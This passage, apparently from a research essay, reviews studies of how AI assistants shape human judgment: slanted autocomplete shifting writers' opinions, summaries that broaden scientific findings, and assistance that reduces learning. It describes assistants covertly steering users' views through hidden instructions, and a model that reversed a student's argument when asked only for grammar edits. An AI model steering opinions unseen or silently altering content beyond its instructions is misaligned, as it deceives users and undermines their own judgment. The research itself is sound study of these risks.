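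Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Workers also said that less of their thinking now went into gathering material and solving the problem, and more into verifying answers, fitting them into their work and supervising the task.

Scrutinizing a tool less can be a good use of a worker's time if the tool is nearly always right about that kind of task. The harm depends on whether her confidence matches the tool's accuracy, which the survey could not test because nobody graded the work. It is also unclear whether trust in the AI reduces scrutiny or whether people give it their easiest tasks, on which they may feel confident in it and have little to think about.

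If the association with self-confidence is causal, self-confidence would protect an experienced researcher better when she reads in her own field than when she reads outside it. A reviewer of alignment papers often has to do both, since one paper may depend on statistics and the next on the internal activity of a neural network.

Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) reports a study of 666 people of different ages and levels of education. Those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking, and cognitive offloading accounted for much of the association in a statistical analysis. Younger participants relied on the tools more and scored lower than older ones. People with more education scored higher, regardless of how much they used AI.

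Gerlich measured everything at about the same time and assigned nobody to use AI or avoid it, so the study does not prove that AI erodes critical thinking, although news coverage often presented it that way. People who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more, in which case their AI use would be a result of how they think rather than the cause. Age could also produce part of the pattern, because younger people differ from older ones in experience as well as in their use of AI. The mediation analysis does not remove the problem, because data that fit a chain from AI use through offloading to weaker thinking can also fit a chain running the other way. Much of the questionnaire also asked people to rate their own habits, so a careful but modest person could receive the same score as a careless one.

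People who build AI systems have similar concerns about themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The staff estimated that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and that it made them 50 percent more productive. Yet more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to verify, and to keep design and strategy for themselves.

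That boundary was already moving, with the share of Claude Code sessions spent on design and planning rising from 1 percent to 10 percent in six months. One engineer compared his growing trust to his use of Google Maps, which he had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now used for his daily commute. The company recruited participants through internal channels and direct outreach. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are several generations old, so the balance has probably moved further since.

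Some staff worried that they would lose the skills they needed to supervise Claude. A security engineer recalled a proposed solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way," meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. If people get that experience by writing and debugging code themselves, and Claude now does much of both, fewer people will be able to catch problems like this. Anthropic's January 2026 randomized trial gives the worry some support, since the developers who learned with AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors.

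The interviews also found that staff had begun asking Claude first about questions they used to take to colleagues. Anthropic discusses this as a matter of workplace relations, but it is also directly relevant to independence. Ten people who consult ten different colleagues hear ten partly different views, and some of those colleagues will raise doubts nobody asked about. If all ten ask Claude instead, each may get a better answer than a busy colleague would have given, but the group hears fewer objections.

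### Conversations in which people give up their judgment

For a paper on what it calls disempowerment, Anthropic also looked for more extreme effects in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Disempowerment is severe when an AI shapes someone's beliefs, values or actions so heavily that she is no longer really judging for herself. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. In reality distortion, her beliefs become less accurate. In value judgment distortion, she weighs things in a way that doesn't reflect what she cares about. In action distortion, she acts against her own values, such as by sending a relative a message that Claude wrote and she would not have written.

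The researchers saw only conversations, not what happened in people's lives, so they measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to it. A Claude model rated the conversations after the team had compared such ratings with human labels. About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion, and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

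A rate of 1 in 1,300 still amounts to about 1,150 conversations in this one sample. The cases cluster among people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance on emotional decisions, so the risk varies between users. If every conversation carried the same risk, a person who had a thousand of them in a year would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one severe case. Because of the clustering, most users face a lower risk than that and a few face a much higher one.

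Less than 1 percent of conversations about science and technology showed disempowerment potential, compared with about 9.5 percent of those about relationships and lifestyle. This is fairly reassuring about the risk of researchers surrendering their judgment entirely, but much less informative about correlated errors, which can occur even when researchers still use their own judgment. If an assistant's summaries led each of a hundred reviewers to score a claim half a point too high, no rater would mark any of those conversations as severe, and most would look like good, attentive work.

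### Why influence is hard to report

People who gave feedback on their conversations rated those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than the baseline. Ratings fell below the baseline when there were signs that people had acted on the advice or on their changed values. But ratings stayed high when people had adopted a false belief and acted on it, as one would expect, since people who still hold a false belief don't know that anything went wrong. The people who give such feedback are self-selected, but the problem is general, because a researcher can't report an error in her review that she hasn't noticed.

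The same applies when the assistant influences a judgment without making an error. To answer "Did the assistant change your opinion?", our reviewer would have to know what she would have concluded from the ten papers without it, and she read them only once. She can't tell from her reasons for the score, because an argument she has accepted from a draft feels like her own. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, most writers who used a slanted assistant thought its suggestions were balanced.

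Self-reports have also been wrong about simpler things that can be timed. Anthropic's staff survey cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objects to the productivity figures in OpenAI's survey for the same reason. Scientists in that survey estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. Glynn told reporters that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

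People may not delegate the kind of work they say they do. Anthropic's engineers said they handed over mostly low-stakes work, and earlier research had found the same of people in general. But when the Stanford lab examined Claude conversations, it found that more than half involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The engineers and the general users are different groups, so this does not show that the engineers were wrong about themselves. The logs may also be misclassified. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that a poorly worded question can lead to sorting mistakes, which are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the originals. OpenAI's study also relied on automatic sorting.

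Self-reports can also make AI look more harmful than it is. Someone who has read that AI weakens thinking may blame it for an ordinary lapse of attention, and less effort can feel like less thought even when the result is as good. People can describe quite well which tasks they bring to an assistant, how long they spend correcting it and what worries them about it. But they cannot tell whether their errors match those of a colleague who used the same tool, because that requires comparing both people's answers with the correct answer, and ideally with the answers of others who worked without the tool.

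## Experiments on whether drafting help changes the writer's opinion

No single writer can tell how an assistant has changed her opinion, but experimenters can estimate the effect on a group by randomly assigning some people to write with an assistant and others to write alone. Random assignment gives the two groups a similar mix of opinions at the start, so if their opinions differ afterward by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the likely cause.

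### An assistant that argues one side

For their experiment on social media, Jakesch and colleagues built a copy of a Reddit discussion page and asked people to reply to a post in at least five sentences. Of the 1,506 participants, 507 wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that favored social media and 491 had one that opposed it. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When writers paused for about a second and a half, a continuation of their text began to appear in gray, letter by letter. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

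To slant the suggestions, the software placed a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model still tended to follow her, so the team inserted a second instruction just before her latest sentence. Raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

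The team measured the posts separately from the writers' opinions and had 500 other people label the sentences in the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People who wrote alone were slightly critical, calling social media bad in 38 percent of their sentences and good in 28 percent. Compared with them, writers with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Each assistant moved the average post by about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ.

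Participants later answered a survey on whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35 percent said yes, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant. The favorable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The assistants changed what people wrote more than twice as much as what they said they believed, so a slanted text is only weak evidence that its writer holds the slanted view.

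Participants earned $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish. Haste seems to explain part of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants moved posts by 0.38 when people wrote for less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. But people chose their own pace, so the slower writers may also have cared or known more about the topic.

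Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who already agreed with their assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

A notable gap in the experiment is that the team did not record participants' opinions beforehand. It worried that stating a view would commit people to it, so it asked them after the task what they had thought before. Their recollections differed somewhat between the groups, but because participants were randomly assigned, this difference is unlikely to reflect their real starting views. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one.

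### More topics, a reading group and warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led the two experiments that followed, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Her team preregistered them, recording its plans before collecting the data. Four of the 2023 paper's five authors took part, so the experiments extend the earlier result but are not an independent check of it.

In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about whether schools should use standardized tests (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the team had instructed to favor testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without help. Afterward everyone answered questions about testing mixed with questions about unrelated topics, which made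 the purpose harder to guess.

On average, people who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. This could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a minority moved a lot. The suggestions also had a larger effect than the list of arguments.

The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent of assisted writers who accepted no suggestions. These writers selected themselves, so other differences between them and the full control group could bias the comparison. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the view in the assistant's suggestions accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the writers who accepted nothing probably started further from that view than average, which makes selection a less likely explanation for their shift.

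In the second experiment, the team filled the gap in the 2023 design by measuring the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. It then assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Assisted writers moved from their earlier positions toward the assistant's, while the control group did not move. Because the assistant leaned both ways, a general drift toward one political side cannot explain the result.

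Roughly three-quarters of the assisted participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The team expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, as similar notices have done against misinformation. It warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterward. Neither notice reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Because the 1,097 people were divided among several groups, the study could have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected one that removed most of the effect.

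A warning might fail because a writer can learn from it which way the suggestions lean, but not how far her own opinion has moved.

Researchers don't know how long the shift lasts. Williams-Ceci's experiments measured only short-term effects, and Jakesch and colleagues called the change in their participants "likely transient" without testing whether it was. A shift that fades within a day would matter little for most opinions, but if a reviewer submits her score the same afternoon, the score would still reflect the shift after her opinion had changed back.

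### How a suggestion could become an opinion

The assistant may have had some of its effect by giving people good arguments they had not considered. But reading the list had less effect than receiving the suggestions, which suggests that new arguments were not the whole cause, though people may have skimmed the list, whereas the suggestions appeared in the sentence they were writing. In the 2023 experiment, assisted writers' posts already leaned toward the assistant's side in the first sentence, and the gap from the control group stayed about the same to the end, which fits poorly with gradual persuasion.

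Another possibility is that people come to believe what they have written. Psychologists explain this in two ways. Under cognitive dissonance, a writer who has defended standardized testing feels uncomfortable because her essay conflicts with her opinion, so she changes the opinion to fit. Under self-perception, she had no firm opinion and infers one from her essay, as an observer would. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, as both explanations predict, but those people also tended to agree with it from the start. In people who accepted no suggestions, either explanation could account for a change of opinion only if the suggestions had slanted the text they composed themselves.

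That could happen if the suggestions crowd out a writer's own thoughts. She pauses to think of a reason, a finished sentence appears, and she judges that sentence instead of continuing to think. Even if she rejects it, the assistant's reasons are now the freshest in her mind. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for this process. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. The interviewer stopped the replay at certain moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

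Many participants said the suggestions interrupted them. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. They usually accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it or if it did not contradict what they had planned to say, a much lower standard than whether it was the point they most wanted to make. One participant had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong." Participants still felt in control because they could reject or change any sentence.

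This is how our reviewer could end up with a slanted assessment even though she believes every sentence in it. Suppose that without the assistant she would have begun with the failed replication in the fourth paper, but the assistant suggests a true sentence about the second paper's large sample. She checks it, finds it correct and builds her paragraph on it. Checking each sentence for accuracy will not reveal that a more important point is missing.

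Bhat and colleagues also analyzed logs from 1,291 of the 2023 sessions and found that people wrote more about topics the assistant had raised, even when the analysis accounted for text they had accepted directly. This is weaker evidence than the interviews because the model continues what the writer has already written. Someone who has started writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness, so the topic may have come from the writer rather than the assistant. The original result also came from these sessions, so they are not a new sample.

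Crowding out fits the evidence best because it can explain why suggestions had more effect than a list and why people who accepted none still shifted. It is compatible with the idea that writing a view leads people to hold it, since crowding out may slant the essay, which may then change the writer's opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. An experiment could identify it by having half of the writers list their own reasons before any suggestions appear. If suggestions work by interrupting the search for reasons, they should have less effect on that half. Naaman likewise uses AI only after he has written down his own thoughts.

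### Assistants that nobody slanted on purpose

Researchers mostly use ordinary assistants that nobody has told to take a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, using it as much or as little as they liked. Of those 55, 27 relied on it heavily. The other 28 used it lightly, either for information or advice or to write less than 40 percent of their text, and 12 of these had it write none of the essay.

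The share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20 percent, for example, would become about 34 percent. Light users' essays resembled those of people without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

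Participants were randomly given access to the model, but they chose how heavily to use it, so the results don't show that heavy use makes people neutral. People with no strong view on money and happiness may have been the most willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not. The experiment also measured only the essays' stance, as classified by GPT-4o, so someone with a firm opinion could have submitted a neutral essay without becoming neutral.

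A second part of the study avoids self-selection by using existing essays. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students each wrote an essay about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The instructions to the models ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

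To compare meanings, the team converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. Embeddings also reflect style, so part of this shift is probably due to more formal wording. Even with minimal edits, for example, the models removed between 31 and 56 percent of the pronouns.

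Some of the edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. But it kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. A reviewer skimming a corrected draft for typos could easily miss a change like this.

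The expert's comments often asked for changes to content, which conflicts with an instruction to fix only grammar. That conflict only partly explains the models' edits that went beyond grammar, since the models added even more emotional language when they were not given the comments. But the test shows only what the models returned, and no writer had the chance to reject it.

In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The researchers told the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23 percent of the time, usually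 slightly, and in 63 percent of cases preferred it to their own paragraph.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident. The increase in confidence was about 18 points for writers whose own text had sounded unusually unsure, and under 3 for those who already sounded confident. Researchers are often right to sound unsure. If our reviewer hesitated because one of the ten papers had a weak control group, an editor reading the polished version might not learn of her doubts.

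Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. But in a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning them that AI tends to make writers seem more extreme did not make them edit more or prefer the AI's version less. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments, although this follow-up measured whether writers accepted the text, not whether their opinions changed.

The two studies seem to disagree, since the AI-assisted essays were more neutral in one and seemed more extreme in the other. This may be because the models were told different things about the writer. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, which it could state more forcefully than she had. A heavy user in the other study could ask for an essay without saying what she thought, and a model that hasn't been given a position may well present both sides. If so, an assistant would express a researcher's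 opinion more forcefully if she told it her verdict, and supply a cautious middle position if she asked for a draft before reaching one. Both studies show that ordinary assistants change the stance a text conveys, but neither measured what writers believed afterward, so they don't show that assistants change writers' opinions.

### Picking up a bias through repetition

Each writing experiment lasted one session, but nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey used AI every day. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied AI's influence over hundreds of judgments, using tasks much simpler than writing.

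In one task, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder. An initial set of 50 people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, a slight bias. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it exaggerated the bias, answering "more sad" for 65 percent of new groups.

Another 50 people then worked with the program for 300 trials. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. Before working with the program, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. In the first block of trials with it, their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7 percent of the time, and by the last block 61.4 percent. They gave these answers before seeing the program's answer to the same faces, so they had learned to judge as it did rather than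 copying its answers.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's did not become more biased, partly because the human answers were less biased and partly because people gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. When the researchers presented the program's answers as another person's, participants still became more biased, but to a lesser degree.

Working with an AI could also make people more accurate. In a second task, participants watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised participants' estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a follow-up with more trials. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more,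 although the two effects were equally strong.

This result complicates the definition of an independent judgment as one reached without first seeing another judge's answer. Suppose our reviewer has scored 99 papers and compared each score with the assistant's. She scores the hundredth before opening the assistant, so she hasn't seen its answer, but she may have learned its standards. Colleagues who use the same tool may have learned them too, so their errors could be correlated even though each of them scored the paper before seeing the tool's score. If the tool's standards are good, the reviewers' scores will have become more accurate as well as more similar.

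Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggest that people can absorb an AI's bias through repeated exposure, but they do not show how strong the effect would be in research. Judging faces seen for half a second is very different from evaluating a paper, where a reader can look again and give reasons. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the learned bias lasts.

### From volunteers to researchers

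None of these experiments set out to recruit researchers or asked people to evaluate scientific evidence. Expertise should offer some protection, because a specialist has often formed objections before a suggestion can keep her from thinking of them. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so their result may not carry over to a scientist who has argued about a method for ten years. But the effect also appeared with the death penalty, on which many people have firm opinions. Expertise also protects a reviewer only within her own field.

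Evidence should also help a reviewer, because she can check her view against the ten papers. The writing task contained nothing that could show a participant her view of social media was wrong. The reviewer also has days to work, while participants had minutes. Both advantages depend on her rereading the papers, and not just a summary from the same assistant.

It is less clear that professional care or knowledge of the problem would protect a researcher. Reviewers have reputations to consider, yet Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-written reviews at a leading machine learning conference stressed different criteria from human ones. Researchers know better than most people that models can be biased, but the participants who received warnings also knew this.

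The form of help also differs. The experiments that measured opinions used suggestions that appeared mid-sentence, while scientists in the usage records typed requests to a chatbot. A researcher who requests a draft can think without interruption before asking, but if she asks first, the draft may completely replace her own search for reasons. None of these experiments compared the two forms, so the effect they measured could be larger or smaller than the effect of chatbot drafts on researchers.

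The assistants in the opinion experiments were set up to argue one side, and of the ways the experiments differ from ordinary use, this is the most likely to make the effect weaker in practice. Suppose an ordinary assistant has a fifth of their influence and moves each user's score by 0.1 on a five-point scale, in the same direction. If a reviewer's score is typically off by a full point, neither she nor her editor would notice the shift. With four otherwise independent reviewers, it would raise the expected squared error of their average by only 4 percent, from 0.25 to 0.26. With a hundred, the expected squared error would double, from 0.01 to 0.02, because averaging shrinks their separate errors but not a shift they all share. An influence too small to matter in any single review could therefore account for half of the error in a field's combined judgment, although the figure of 0.1 is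 only an assumption and a different assistant could push some of the reviewers the other way.

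## Experiments on summaries, notes and the effort of thinking

People in the writing experiments mostly wrote from what they already knew. A reviewer, however, has to learn what ten papers contain before she can form an opinion of them. An assistant can do much of that work too, by summarizing the papers and taking notes. If a summary is wrong, it will mislead her about the evidence, and even if it is right, she may understand and remember less than if she had read the papers herself.

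### How summaries widen a finding

Scientists usually limit a result to the people, doses and period they studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether summaries written by language models keep those limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full clinical articles, and compared the conclusions in each summary with those in the original.

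They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of a specific or counted group ("patients" rather than "the patients in this trial"), used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action instead of describing a result.

One of the abstracts reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. According to the abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide in its summary as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of an effect on body mass index. A doctor who reads only the summary can't tell that the trial stopped after six months, so she has no reason to ask whether the benefit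 lasts a year. She may also take "effective" to mean that the drug compares well with other drugs, which the trial did not test.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Most models produced many more when they summarized the same abstracts:

| Model | Broad conclusions per 100 summaries, plain request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
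| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40 of 100 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts did, and the difference only narrowly missed statistical significance.

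Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts describe new research for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion (the ratio of summaries with one to summaries without) were almost five times as high for the models as for the experts. But few researchers have a specialist to summarize their reading, and other human summarizers, such as press offices, might well exaggerate more than these experts did. An earlier study of clinical texts had also rated models' summaries above human ones for completeness and correctness.

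These figures probably overstate how often a summary would seriously mislead someone. A change of tense was enough to count, so a summary stating that coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat counted as broader than an abstract stating that it did not. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. The rates may be quite different now, but not necessarily lower, because most of the newer models in this test did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during post-training prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

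For a group of reviewers, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3. LLaMA 3.3 widened 71 and narrowed 2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet widened 22 and narrowed 2. Even if the reviewers used models from different companies, they would all tend to see findings that looked more general than they were, and averaging their scores would not remove that shared error.

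Setting a model's temperature (how randomly it picks words) to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent compared with a typical setting. But it also makes the model give nearly the same summary to everyone who makes the same request, so its readers' errors become more alike.

### What note-taking does for a reader

Suppose our reviewer reads the appendix of the seventh paper and writes, "Effect gone when questions reworded. Did the model just learn the phrasing?" To write this, she had to decide that the result mattered more than the rest of the page and put it in her own words, which is hard to do without understanding it. She also connected it to a possible explanation. A week later, the note will help her remember the result and some of what she was thinking when she read it.

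Psychologists generally find that people remember material better when they have worked with its meaning. How much note-taking helps depends on the kind of notes. In their literature review for *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues write that copying sentences word for word may keep a reader's attention on the surface of a text. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that note-taking helped relatively little on tests of higher-order thinking.

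Kreijkes and colleagues, from Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research, compared taking notes with using an AI chatbot in seven English secondary schools in 2024. They analyzed results from 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, who each studied two passages of under 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. Every pupil studied one passage with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which could explain words and ideas or summarize the text. For the other, about half took notes without the chatbot, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot as well. Pupils spent 10 to 15 minutes on each passage and took a surprise test three days later.

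Pupils who took notes unaided got 10.8 of 20 points on questions about facts in the text, compared with 8.8 when the same pupils had used only the chatbot. On questions that required them to connect ideas, they got 4.9 of 12 points, compared with 4.0. Pupils who combined notes with the chatbot also did better than when they used the chatbot alone, but by less, with 9.7 points against 9.0 on facts and 4.1 against 3.8 on connecting ideas. When asked to write down everything they could remember, they did no better with the combination than with the chatbot alone. Note-takers spent slightly longer on the task, but time spent did not predict scores.

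However, 42 percent of the pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking, while 27 percent preferred note-taking. On average, the pupils also rated the chatbot as more helpful for understanding and learning the text. Among those who preferred the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes, the most common reason was that it did the work for them.

The trial had no group of pupils who only read the passage, so it shows that taking notes was better than using a chatbot, but using a chatbot may still have been better than reading with no help. Many pupils said the chatbot made difficult material easier to understand, which could matter more to a scientist reading outside her field than to a pupil reading a short passage written for schools.

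None of this evidence concerns researchers reading papers, or professionals using a tool to take notes in meetings. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) notes that few studies of AI reading and note-taking tools measure comprehension at all. A researcher already knows how to read a paper and has a framework to fit new facts into, so she might lose less than a pupil does. But each of the ten papers is as new to her as the missile crisis was to the pupils, and several days later she too has to use what she read.

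### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on AI and mental effort. The team, based at the MIT Media Lab, recruited 54 people from universities around Boston, mostly students but also a few postdocs and research scientists. In each of three sessions, participants wrote a 20-minute essay on a question such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support. One group of 18 could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web without AI, and the third worked with no tools. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG).

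The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are linked. Its members also felt less ownership of their essays. After the first session, none of them could correctly quote a sentence they had written minutes earlier, while 15 of 18 web searchers and 16 of 18 unaided writers could. The researchers called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt," and the phrase spread widely.

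The difference in quoting shrank once people knew the question was coming. In the second session, 14 members of the ChatGPT group gave a correct quotation, compared with 16 in each of the other groups. In the third session, 12 members of the ChatGPT group did. This suggests that they could still remember an essay but had at first paid little attention to sentences they had not composed. Quoting also matters less than understanding. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants to summarize their main arguments, but Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in a comment on the paper that it does not report the answers.

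Claims of lasting harm depend on a fourth session, to which only 18 people returned. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and nine who had written unaided now used it. Seven people in one group gave a correct quotation and only one in the other did, but the paper is inconsistent about which group did better. Stanković and colleagues point out that it was the former ChatGPT users according to the results section, but the other group according to the discussion. If the results section is right, quoting depended on whether people used ChatGPT that day, and three earlier sessions with it had done no harm.

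Stanković and colleagues estimate that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found the EEG statistics hard to assess, because the team ran up to 1,000 tests without fully explaining how it chose them or corrected for their number. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thought. The experiment shows fairly clearly that people remember little of a text they did not write and did not expect to be asked about, but it is poor evidence that using an assistant weakens the mind.

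### Practicing with the answers available

Larger trials have tested whether people who work with an AI assistant do worse when they work without it. Surveys had already linked AI use to weaker critical thinking, but they could not show which caused the other.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which nearly a thousand high school students practiced mathematics problems and then took an exam without help. The trial took place at a school in Turkey over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A control group practiced with textbooks and class notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with prompts designed to protect learning.

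During practice, students with GPT Base did 48 percent better than the control group and students with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. On the exam, the GPT Base group did 17 percent worse than the control group. The business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton reports that the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. Its advantage in practice had therefore brought no measurable gain in learning. The quality of work that people produce with an assistant can be a poor guide to what they have learned. By the same reasoning, an editor cannot infer from an excellent AI-assisted review that the reviewer understands the papers.

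Ten to fifteen minutes with an assistant can be enough to produce such an effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Oxford, MIT and UCLA. Online participants worked on a series of problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so these participants could type "answer?" and receive a correct one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

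| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because weak participants in the AI group could pass by asking for answers. In the second experiment, the team based exclusions on a pretest taken before anyone had help. The gap fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

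Liu and colleagues emphasize lost persistence, but giving up can explain only about half of the gap in problems solved. In the second experiment, the AI group solved 6 percentage points fewer problems and skipped 3 points more. Even if they could have solved all the extra problems they skipped, a gap of 3 points would remain. The other two experiments show a similar split. The rest of the gap came from wrong answers, perhaps because people who had asked for solutions had practiced less.

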